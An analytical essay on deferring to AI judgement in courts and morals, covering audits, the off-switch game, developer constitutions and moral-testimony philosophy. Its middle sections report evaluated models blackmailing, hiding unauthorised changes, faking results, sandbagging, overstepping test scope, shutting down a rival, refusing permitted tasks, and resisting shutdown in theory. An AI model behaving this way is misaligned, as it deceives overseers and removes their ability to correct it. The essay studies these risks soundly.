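But an unsound system might do well wherever people check it. Suppose the judge starts with a 75 per cent chance that the system's values are sound, a 20 per cent chance that they are unsound and it does badly everywhere, and a 5 per cent chance that they are unsound but it does as well as a sound system when checked. A long run of good results rules out the second possibility and raises the third to 0.05/(0.75 + 0.05), or about 6 per cent. Another 10,000 good results won't reduce that figure, because a sound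 system would produce them equally often. Six per cent is low enough for ordinary payment orders but too high where an unsound system's mistakes would be ten times as bad as the judge's.

This can happen without any deceit. Viktor, the mediator who aimed only at getting both sides to sign, had a perfect record until a dispute involved someone who wasn't there to sign. It can also happen because somebody else has bad aims. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The bad aims were the company's, and a company whose best customers are landlords could have bad aims too.

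Checking also requires someone who can recognise a wrong verdict. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time will disagree with a sound system in 32 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, and she will usually be the one who is wrong. If an otherwise identical system deliberately gave the wrong verdict in one case in 100, she would disagree with it in about 32.4 per cent of cases, and she would have to check more than 50,000 cases to notice the difference reliably. Cases with known answers would make her a better checker, but a system that could recognise them would have the strongest reason to behave well in those cases.

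### What tests of models' aims have found

One well-known test illustrates the difficulty. Researchers placed 16 models in fictitious companies, gave them access to email, and let them discover that someone planned to replace them or that the company's goals conflicted with theirs. According to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one version. The researchers had deliberately left it few alternatives, so the result does not estimate how it behaves in ordinary use. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that several later models, trained differently, never attempted blackmail in the original test. It also warned that knowledge of the test might have affected the results.

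A follow-up study used new scenarios. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and hid them in 11. Once it altered files so that an experiment seemed to work, although the model had not applied the treatment being studied. The researchers warn against ranking models by safety from 20 runs of scenarios chosen to expose failures. But the study shows that a perfect score on an old test may not carry over to a new one. A court that relied on such a score would be assuming that it held for disputes nobody has tested.

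Some models also reason about the tests themselves. OpenAI found that a model may correctly work out that it is in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction. In some scenarios the model's reasoning became so elaborate that the researchers had difficulty telling whether it had concluded it was in a test. A model's answers may therefore partly reflect its beliefs about the examiners, and if it misjudges what they want, it may look worse than it is.

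Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deception, describes an earlier case in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*. It found that GPT-5 would sometimes deliberately do badly in a test to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. Strong statements of a goal in its instructions greatly affected how much it deceived. A system could similarly protect bad aims by giving the answers it expected its examiners to want, and developers would then see no reason to correct it.

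OpenAI's researchers could study their model's beliefs about the tests because it wrote out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, drew on interviews with 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which examines how well people will be able to oversee AI systems as they become more capable. According to the paper, overseers have to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. A court that could see only an AI's verdict, and not its reasoning, would find all three tasks harder.

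Some worrying behaviour involves no concealment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Exame reports another incident, in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to demonstrate how to use web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder, invented a tip and sent it to the police, whose system classified it as spam. The model's instructions had forbidden several sensitive actions but had not mentioned submitting forms.

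Neither incident shows that a model wanted to hurt anyone, but a judge would be alarmed to learn that a clerk she relied on had invented evidence because the task called for an example. For her purposes, an aim can be unsound just because it leaves out something important, as Viktor's did.

### How confident the developers are

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Misalignment means having aims that conflict with what people intend. The report treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as a separate risk. It acknowledges that this kind may be harder to find than Anthropic expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review may catch mistakes, but it is poor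 evidence on whether to trust Claude.

Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one experiment behind the change, several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arguments for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the methods in Anthropic's report but affirmed that the risk was low. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

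Part of Anthropic's case is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. People have more reason to defer to a more capable system, but such a system may also be better at hiding what it can do. A system worth deferring to on hard questions might therefore need a different argument.

These reviews concern catastrophes, such as a model sabotaging its developer's research. A court has to worry about milder faults, such as a slight preference for the side with the better-written letters. Evidence that a model won't sabotage anything is little help in ruling out such a preference, which even a perfectly honest model could have. Nobody has a well-founded figure for *u* in lease disputes.

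### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a machine has reason to defer to people. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait, giving a human the chance to switch it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain whether the action would do so.

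Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who always knows what is good will allow the action when it is worth +10 and prevent it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone even if nobody has ordered it to, because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

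Humans make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. A human who errs 40 per cent of the time is no help, and one who errs more often makes things worse.

The robot would also be wrong 40 per cent of the time if it always acted, and the match is not a coincidence. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, which is more than one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better exactly when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the robot should defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does. The track-record argument for deferring to a more reliable judge has the same logic. Within this game, a system that knows it is wiser than its overseers has no reason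 to let them overrule it.

That would be fine if its values were sound. Suppose the system thinks it is right 95 per cent of the time, and its human overseer errs 30 per cent of the time. The system believes it is in the first row of this table, but if its values are unsound and it is right only 20 per cent of the time, it is really in the second:

| | Acts immediately | Lets the human decide |
|---|---|---|
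| Sound values | 9 | 6.5 |
| Unsound values | −6 | −1 |

Keeping human control makes the outcome 2.5 worse if the system's values are sound and 5 better if they are not. People should therefore keep control if the chance of unsound values is above one third, the same threshold as in the judge's case. The threshold would be much lower if the harm were greater or irreversible.

A modest system could apply this reasoning to itself. If it put the chance that its values were unsound at one in three, it would estimate that it was right 70 per cent of the time and see no advantage in overruling the human. But this protects people only from systems that aim to have sound values, because a system whose goal is for landlords to win has no reason to consider whether that goal is mistaken.

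Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) raises a related problem. A system that learns people's values has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction only while it regards the instruction as evidence about what is good. If programmers have given it a mistaken model of human preferences, it may be confident that the instruction is an error and ignore it, so the safeguard can fail in the very situation it was meant for. The game is still a good argument for building systems that are uncertain about what people want, but developers who need a system to accept shutdown regardless of how sure it is must give it another reason to do so.

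### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and Microsoft have both written documents on how their models should behave when a model's judgement conflicts with a human's. Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The constitution asks Claude to have good values and exercise ethical judgement, but generally to give higher priority to "broad safety", which mainly means not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI.

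Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may object to an instruction and, like a conscientious objector, refuse to help with something it considers seriously wrong, even if the instruction comes from Anthropic. It may not lie, sabotage the work, or resist being shut down or retrained. If a court asked Claude to draft an eviction order that it thought cruel, Claude could say so and decline, but it could not deliberately write a defective order so that the tenant would win on appeal.

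Anthropic asks Claude not to act against its overseers because training is imperfect. A version of Claude could have mistaken values without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct them. Anthropic accepts in Claude's constitution that Claude will therefore sometimes hold back when acting against its overseers would have been right. The constitution also says that Claude's commitment to safety should not depend on Claude finding this argument convincing. The off-switch game shows why, since a system that was sure of its own wisdom would not be convinced.

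Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, gives models less room for aims of their own. According to Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026), the Code defines a model's goals as those of its users, its operators and the Code itself. Microsoft accepts that its models may be less general, autonomous or capable as a result. A model must not resist shutdown and must stop at an agreed point unless someone authorises it to continue. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task if it can't finish it without breaking the Code.

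The Code also affects advice. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that one of Microsoft's proposed tests checks whether a model declines to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user. A tenant could presumably still ask what would happen if she accepted a settlement, but the model should leave the choice to her.

The two companies differ more about what should guide a model in ordinary use than about shutdown. The constitution argues that a model trained only to conform would have no other ethical grounding if it ever stopped conforming. Similarly, someone who obeys the law only because his employer tells him to is dangerous once he decides to ignore the employer. An advantage of Microsoft's approach is that an obedient tool is easier to predict. ITmedia reports that Mythos 5 sometimes refused tasks that its instructions allowed,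 or tried to negotiate their scope, on the grounds that they might cause harm. Anthropic worries that such judgements make the model's behaviour harder to anticipate.

But Microsoft can't avoid ethical judgement altogether. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains that Microsoft's models must weigh the risk of enabling harm against that of refusing a legitimate request, considering how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be. Somebody's values have to determine how severe an eviction is compared with a lost month's rent. In its public consultation, Microsoft asks how it can better "cement the right values in our models", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The draft code has not yet shaped any model, and Microsoft plans to use a revised version from 2027.

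Both policies make most sense while nobody can verify a model's values, and Anthropic expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones, even though the companies describe their documents as provisional. If that is right, a rule suited to a period of uncertainty, along with any mistake in it, could remain in place after that period ends.

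### The cost of refusing good advice

Refusing to defer to the system can also harm people. If there is a 10 per cent chance that its values are unsound, and all mistakes are equally bad, a judge who refuses to follow it will be right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for a judge who follows it. In 1,000 disputes, that is an expected 175 more wrong verdicts. The people harmed by them are harder to notice than the victims of a system with unsound values, because nobody publishes the verdicts that the system would have given. Officials may face an inquiry for allowing a bad system, but probably won't for keeping out a good one.

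Developers can make a similar mistake by counting every refusal as safe. Caroline Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, describes Anthropic's example of a model that refuses all questions about suicide. It would do well on a test that only counts refusals but would leave people in crisis without support. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it accepts harmful ones. A court that records when judges overrule a system should likewise count how often they rejected good advice.

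A judge can often use an AI system's advice without trusting its aims. If the system says that a bank statement shows a new tenant paying rent from April, she can check the statement herself. A system with bad aims could still mislead her by mentioning only the documents that help the landlord, so she should also ask for the best evidence on the other side, preferably from a different system or from the tenant's lawyer. This takes time, and it works better for facts than for deciding whether the landlord's efforts were reasonable.

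Suppose that checking such leads makes her right 80 per cent of the time instead of 70. She then gains two fifths of the improvement a sound system offered, without deferring to it. She also has less reason to defer on the rest, since the highest chance of unsound values she should accept falls from one third to one fifth.

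## Taking moral conclusions on trust

Many philosophers think there would be something wrong with believing an AI system's moral conclusions just because it had reached them, even if an audit could establish that its values were sound and that it answered moral questions correctly more often than almost anyone.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, gives the best-known example. He relies on Google Maps to find restaurants in New York and sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions, such as whether the taste of a steak justifies the suffering of an animal. Relying on this app seems wrong to Howell, even if moral questions have objective answers and the app is known to be reliable. The puzzle is why it should be worse than relying on the map.

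Relying on others in moral matters is not always puzzling. If a woman stops eating fish because a biologist tells her that fish feel pain, she has taken a fact on trust and drawn the moral conclusion herself. Pure moral deference means accepting a moral conclusion on another's word when one already knows the relevant facts. For example, a man may ask his priest whether to lie to his parents when they ask if they were good parents. He already values honesty and respect for parents, and wants help weighing them. Howell finds it more troubling if the man comes away with a value he didn't have before and can't derive from the ones he had.

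A judge who asks a system whether the landlord advertised the flat is relying on it for a fact. If she knows all the facts and asks whether it would be fair to hold the tenant to the lease, she is asking for a moral conclusion.

### Whether anyone can identify a moral expert

One explanation of the puzzle is that there are no moral experts, or that nobody can tell who they are. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, attributes this view to the philosopher Sarah McGrath. People can check a moral adviser's record only if they know the right answers, and if they know those, they seem not to need the adviser.

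Howell replies that someone who is a good judge of some moral questions can test an adviser on those and then rely on the adviser for others. People also trust physicists whose work only a handful of other physicists can check. Fileva adds that most of us know someone wiser than we are about at least some moral matters.

Howell also imagines a man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should take his own word for it. But if he discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it would be odd to adopt the belief for that reason. He may have no more reason to doubt his past judgement than his present judgement, so doubts about the adviser can't fully explain why this is odd.

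### Knowing that something is wrong without knowing why

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses another explanation, that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgements. Suppose a man learns from Google Morals that it is wrong to hurt animals that can't reason. If someone then asks him about animals that have no conception of themselves, he may have to go back to the app, because he doesn't know why the first answer was right. He is like the niece who could read out her aunt's advice but couldn't adapt it.

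This is a loss, but it may not be a reason to ignore the app. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but argues that this makes relying on it less than ideal rather than bad. The man wouldn't understand animal suffering any better if he had ignored a reliable answer.

Howell doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains why taking moral conclusions on trust seems wrong. He imagines Sam, who has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. Sam can explain what either theory implies about any case, and he asks an app called Google Morals which theory is true. If the app correctly answers utilitarianism, Sam understands why his conclusions follow, but something still seems wrong with how he reached them. Howell also imagines Ursula, who can't explain her moral views and leaves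 theory to others. But she reliably does the right thing and has fitting feelings about it, so most of us would rather have her than Sam as a neighbour.

Fileva has a similar objection. Many people feel sure that they may divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but may not push a man in front of it, and can't explain the difference. Few philosophers think people must give up these judgements until they can explain them. If people can acceptably trust their own intuitions without understanding, a lack of understanding can't be what makes it unacceptable to trust someone else's.

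### Deference and character

Howell's own explanation is about character. A generous person gives reliably, wants to give, and feels good about it afterwards. Someone who gives because Google Morals recommends it may do none of this without the app. His belief that he should give is little connected to the rest of his character, and his action doesn't come from generosity.

A person who defers on moral questions does have one virtue, since he cares about getting them right and has found a good way to do it. Howell accepts that deferring is often best, and that young children and sociopaths should defer a great deal, but he claims that a person who needs to defer lacks something worth having. Fileva objects that people who follow a gut feeling they can't defend also fall short of perfect virtue, yet we don't usually think it improper for them to have moral opinions.

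According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and McGrath make the stronger claim that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. Howell rejects a version of this. If a priest tells two children, Bobby and Sally, that lying is wrong, Bobby may tell the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Sally learned this from the priest, but his saying it isn't her reason for being honest.

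A tenant who only wants a fair verdict has less reason to care about the judge's character. But it still matters indirectly, because a judge who relies on a machine for good verdicts may be unable to notice a cruel one.

### The case for ordinary moral advice

Sliwa (*In defense of moral testimony*, 2012) thinks that taking moral conclusions on trust is no more problematic than taking other conclusions on trust, and that people do it all the time. For example, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They know that those parents would be happy to pay, so they aren't missing a fact. They ask a friend because they stand to gain from one of the answers and don't trust themselves to be impartial.

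An adviser may also have had more practice at recognising unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill with reading X-rays, where a doctor who has seen many images can tell signs of disease from harmless blotches. If Sliwa is right, a beginner who defers for a while may learn to recognise unfairness without help.

Sliwa explains the odd examples in other ways. One man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child. It is alarming that he doesn't know, but since he doesn't, he is right to ask. In an example from Hills, Eleanor takes a reliable friend's word that eating meat is wrong. The trouble here is that the question is controversial, and another equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Asking one expert wouldn't settle whether a disputed Monet is genuine, either. Other people ask for advice so that they can blame the adviser afterwards, which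 is unattractive whatever the question is about.

Fileva thinks this leaves Sliwa with a dilemma. If the answer is obvious, something is wrong with a person who has to ask, and if it is controversial, one person's word can't settle it. The wedding case seems to escape the dilemma, because the couple's own interests make the question hard for them, while sensible outsiders might mostly agree on the answer. Many court disputes are probably like this. But people who hope for a machine wiser than any human want help with questions like Eleanor's. She should give a machine's answer more weight than a friend's only if she has some reason to think the machine is a better judge than the advisers who disagree with it.

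### When everybody asks the same adviser

Fileva thinks moral deference seems stranger than other kinds of deference because many modern Western societies treat moral questions as ones that everybody should help answer, so each person has a duty to use their own judgement. Nobody expects this in physics, or objects when one diner lets another calculate the tip. In societies that expect people to follow a holy book or their elders, moral deference seems much less strange.

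Some arithmetic supports her point. Suppose 101 people consider a moral question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all adopt the answer of a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, each person's chance of being right rises to 90 per cent, but the majority's falls to 90 per cent too. Deferring to the machine can therefore make sense for each person while making the group less reliable.

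Like the advantage of a panel of judges, this result depends on people making different mistakes. In Charleston in 1800, most respectable people made the same mistake about slavery, so a machine that disagreed with them could have been valuable. But if people had adopted the machine's views without thinking about them, nobody would have been able to notice its mistakes about other things.

### Revising a judgement without adopting a new one

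In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore a middle view: testimony can be a reason to revise a moral judgement but never a reason to form one. Suppose a woman quickly works out that her share of a restaurant bill is £17.88, but the nine other diners all get £17.99. She should become less confident in her answer even before she checks it, because theirs suggest she has made a mistake.

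On the middle view, moral disagreement can work in the same way. Suppose a man thinks eating meat is acceptable, and a thoughtful friend who has considered the same arguments tells him it is wrong. He now has some reason to think he misjudged the arguments, so he may become less sure or suspend judgement. But he shouldn't start believing that eating meat is wrong just because his friend says so. The objection about understanding doesn't apply here, because a person who gives up a belief hasn't acquired a new one that he can't explain. Doubting oneself doesn't have to threaten one's independence either. Someone who learns that he was drugged when he formed an opinion is sensible to become less confident in it.

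The middle view works best when the two people are equally reliable. Suppose a judge is 70 per cent confident that holding the tenant to the lease would be fair, and an equally reliable colleague disagrees. If their errors are independent, her confidence should fall to 50 per cent, and she should suspend judgement. But if a system that is right 90 per cent of the time disagrees with her, she should, by the earlier arithmetic, become 79 per cent confident that it would be unfair. Under the middle view, she would have to stop at 50 per cent, and it isn't clear why she should ignore the rest of the evidence. She also has to rule for one side, so she can't suspend judgement for long.

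Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest a further limit. They imagine Bertie, who is honest and whose moral judgements are as reliable as a saint's, but who doesn't act on them. He says that eating meat is wrong, yet he eats only steak and invests in factory farms. They think his opinion should count for less than the saint's, and perhaps not at all, because moral inquiry aims at getting people to act rightly as well as to agree. This seems doubtful if Bertie is as reliable as the saint. His hypocrisy is a good reason not to admire him, but someone deciding whether to eat meat needs to know how often he is right.

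An AI system that condemns eating meat does not eat, so it can neither follow nor violate its own advice. The closest equivalent to Bertie would be a system that advises litigants to be honest but conceals its own mistakes, and that concealment would be a reason to distrust what it said on any subject.

### The testimony gap

The arguments so far apply to human advisers as well as machines. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, have one that applies only to machines. It builds on the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom, and runs roughly as follows:

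1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it, which includes having to defend it and being open to blame if it is wrong.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for anything.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person takes responsibility for it.

Brandom supports the first premise with the example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't grab a favourite toy and run, and doesn't understand what would follow if the words were true. Adults don't take the announcement as a report of a fire. Sparrow and Flenady think a machine's statements are similar, because it can't vouch for what it says. Their own reasons for the second premise concern remorse, punishment and the lack of an expressive face and body, but the argument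 depends only on the widely shared conclusion that machines aren't responsible for what they do. Anyone who thinks a future machine could be a moral agent will accept that conclusion only for now.

The obvious reply is that a thermometer isn't responsible for anything either, but its reading is still evidence of the temperature. Brandom himself accepts that when a parrot reliably squawks "That is red!" on seeing something red, people can infer that something red is there, just as they can from a light sensor.

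Sparrow and Flenady, who compare AI outputs to the parrot's squawks, can accept much of this reply. They say that a person may watch a machine, conclude that its outputs track something, and form beliefs accordingly, but is then responsible for the conclusion. Most of us trust thermometers because manufacturers and other users have already vouched for them. Sparrow and Flenady seem right about responsibility. If so, the fourth step is true only of a machine that nobody has reason to think reliable, and it is equally true of an unfamiliar thermometer found in a drawer. A machine's output can therefore be evidence even when it is not testimony.

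The reply is weaker for moral questions. People can check a thermometer in ice and in boiling water. They can check an AI system's moral judgment most easily on clear cases, such as slavery and torture for fun, but nobody needs its help with those. A thermometer that is accurate between 0 and 100 degrees may be useless in a furnace, and a system that gets the clear cases right may be wrong about eating meat. Good results on clear cases are some evidence about hard ones, but that evidence is weakest where people would most like to defer to the system.

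The argument also allows a judge to check what a system points out, as she could with the bank statement. What she finds doesn't depend on whether the system asserted anything.

In court, the testimony gap matters most when someone challenges the verdict. If a tenant asks why she has to leave and the judge answers that the system said so, that is an excuse rather than a justification. The judge could justify relying on the system by showing that it is reliable on such questions. Sparrow and Flenady worry about a different situation, in which an institution holds someone responsible for outputs that person could not check. A judge with five minutes for each draft could easily be in that position. Sparrow and Flenady think a community can set standards for who may vouch for a machine, but that the gap can be "only plastered over", because the community may always discover later that it trusted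 the machine too readily.

### How people respond to AI moral advice

Philosophers mostly ask whether people should defer. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three UK studies of whether they do. GPT-4o gave the advice, which concerned everyday conflicts between selfishness and consideration. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online.

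In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read considerate advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a philosopher with a doctorate made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people first tried an adviser that was either helpful or ridiculous. When someone asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the ridiculous version recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant. People rated it far worse than the helpful version, but its later, sensible-looking advice about a dilemma influenced them about as much.

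In the third study, all 663 participants read a recommendation to take the selfish option. It came with reasonable arguments, absurd arguments (for instance, that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated at $200), or only a neutral summary of the dilemma. Adding reasonable arguments made the recommendation no more persuasive. With only the summary, it moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, while with absurd arguments it moved them about 7 points the other way. The researchers hadn't predicted this backfire effect, so it needs confirming.

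Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice looks good enough and then defer to it. The results fit that conclusion, but they could also be explained by people who read only the recommendation thinking of the good reasons themselves. Those reasons were fairly obvious, such as the usefulness of another $100. A better test would use good reasons that few people think of on their own.

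People who read the good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, even though their answers had moved no further than other people's. If judges are like these people, a judge's sincere statement that a system's arguments convinced her is weak evidence that they did.

### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

On the middle view, someone else's opinion should sometimes make people suspend judgement. Experiments from July 2026 suggest that AI advice can have the opposite effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that one AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would usually lead to a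 wrong answer.

In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people who could consult it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered correctly 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for those with it. Where the researchers measured confidence on a 100-point scale, it was about 30 without AI and about 76 with it.

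Financial incentives helped a little in another experiment, where participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. People without AI declined 41 per cent of the questions and got 27 per cent right, while people with AI declined 8 per cent and got 16 per cent right. At those rates, a typical person would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

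These were questions about films, and the advice was deliberately wrong. For most of the questions, the newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried were right more than half the time, and it would be sensible to decline less often with advice from those models. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for moral questions. It would be more worrying there, because a person who gets the colour of a turtle wrong can look it up, but if advice keeps a judge from asking for another document, she may never discover that she needed it.

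### Moral deskilling

Moral deskilling means losing the ability to make good moral judgements through lack of practice. Shannon Vallor warned of it, and Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, develop the concern as it applies to AI moral advisers. They cite research which found that people who constantly use satellite navigation become worse at finding their way. If people always ask a machine what is right, they may do well until it is unavailable, and then do no better than before they started using it, or even worse.

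This prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it from navigation is indirect, and there is also evidence against it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai mention that professional players of the board game Go improved after studying how AI systems play. However, a Go player can find out whether a new move wins, while a person who copies a moral judgement may get no such feedback. The players also kept playing their own games, just as Sliwa's trainee doctor keeps looking at X-rays while asking a supervisor about the difficult ones.

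Landes, Voinea and Uszkai therefore distinguish "authority machines", which tell people what to do, from "inspiration machines", which help them work it out. The difference is like that between telling someone it is raining, so that she relies on your word, and pointing at the window so that she sees the rain herself. An authority machine might tell a diner to order the vegan pizza, while an inspiration machine might ask why someone would choose it over the steak. They prefer a Socratic design, which mostly asks questions, to a system that applies values the user has entered in advance, because such a system gives the user no reason to reconsider those values.

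An inspiration machine also avoids some of the other objections to deference. People who see a reason for themselves understand their conclusion, and they don't need the machine to be sincere or responsible. Even a joke can help someone see a reason. In another of the paper's examples, a biologist's colleague always teases her that she got her statistics wrong, and one day the joke makes her think of a real mistake.

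One practical difficulty is that users have to take the machine's questions seriously without treating them as hidden instructions, and "Are you sure you want the steak?" is easy to hear as one. Another is that thinking is tiring, and a person who wants an answer can get one from a different system in seconds. The laptop experiment suggests that adding reasons to a recommendation isn't enough, since people may follow the recommendation and skip the reasons. Asking for a provisional answer first, as a court might ask its judges, would at least make users think before they saw the recommendation.

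The right design also depends on the user. A tenant with a hearing tomorrow may need a clear answer more than moral growth, and a system that only asked her questions could leave her worse off. Questions suit a judge better because she needs practice in moral reasoning.

Researchers could test whether the designs differ in the way their supporters hope by giving some trainee judges a system that issues verdicts, others a system that asks questions, and others no system. After six months, all of them would decide new cases unaided. Some of the case files should leave out a fact needed for a fair verdict, so that the right response is to say "I don't know" and ask for it.

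## Whether a wiser judge would have the right to decide

Suppose an AI system decides 95 out of 100 lease disputes correctly, the local judge decides 80 correctly, and a thorough audit has found nothing wrong with the system's values. The system orders a tenant to pay €2,000, and she refuses. Whether court officers may now take the money from her account is a question of legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions. The system's accuracy may help give it that right, but political philosophers disagree about how much.

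### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz thought an authority's decision should replace people's own reasons. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authorities exist to serve the people they direct and should base their decisions on reasons those people already have. On his account, someone normally has authority over another person if that person would act on her own reasons better by following the authority's directives than by deciding for herself.

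The tenant has reason to pay what she owes, and the landlord has reason to accept it. But each would gain from a mistake in their own favour, so both will probably judge the sum less accurately than a neutral court. On Raz's view, this helps give the court authority over them, and a more accurate system would seem to have a stronger claim to authority.

Raz accepted that, on his account, authority varies from person to person. A government may have authority over most people about drug safety, but not over an expert pharmacologist. But a court could not operate if every landlord who taught contract law were free to ignore it. The best reply is that even this landlord has reason to want the dispute to end, and it ends only if both sides accept the same decision. Raz therefore thought political authorities need effective power as well as good judgement.

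This makes acceptance important. Suppose the judge is right in 80 per cent of cases and the machine in 95 per cent, but losing parties obey the judge 90 per cent of the time and the machine 70 per cent, whether or not the verdict is right. The judge then produces a correct verdict that the loser obeys in 72 cases out of 100 (0.80 × 0.90), and the machine in about 67 (0.95 × 0.70). The machine does better only if losers obey it more than about 76 per cent of the time. Court officers can force people to pay, but that costs money and causes resentment.

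Raz later added that an authority is legitimate only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. A system that was better than people at choosing their spouses would not have the right to make that choice for them. The rent is different because neither party can settle it alone without deciding for the other. But a community might have reason to have its own members apply its laws, even if they would be somewhat less accurate, and Raz's theory allows that.

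### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) contains the best-known objection to rule by the wise. He accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others, but he denies that their knowledge gives them the right to rule. To those who think it does, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A financial adviser may manage a client's savings far better than the client does, but she has no right to invest them without the client's permission.

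Estlund thinks nobody may rule others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Even if education improves political judgement, for example, people can reasonably suspect that the educated share some hidden bias that outweighs the benefit, and they don't have to identify the bias. A tenant could similarly suspect a hidden bias in a system that a company built and sold to the courts.

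If audits became good enough to make that suspicion unreasonable, the objection would be weaker. A tenant who only said she wanted a human judge would then have to explain why her demand was reasonable and not a prejudice. Estlund's theory alone doesn't settle whether such a demand is reasonable.

A human judge can also be asked "what makes you boss?" She can decide the case because the legislature passed a law creating her court, and officials appointed her under it. Her authority doesn't come from being wise, since a retired judge may be wiser. A legislature could presumably pass a law that gave the same power to a machine. The machine's accuracy would be a reason to pass the law, but its authority would come from the law itself. Estlund's objection therefore counts against a machine that takes power because it is wise, but not obviously against one that receives it democratically.

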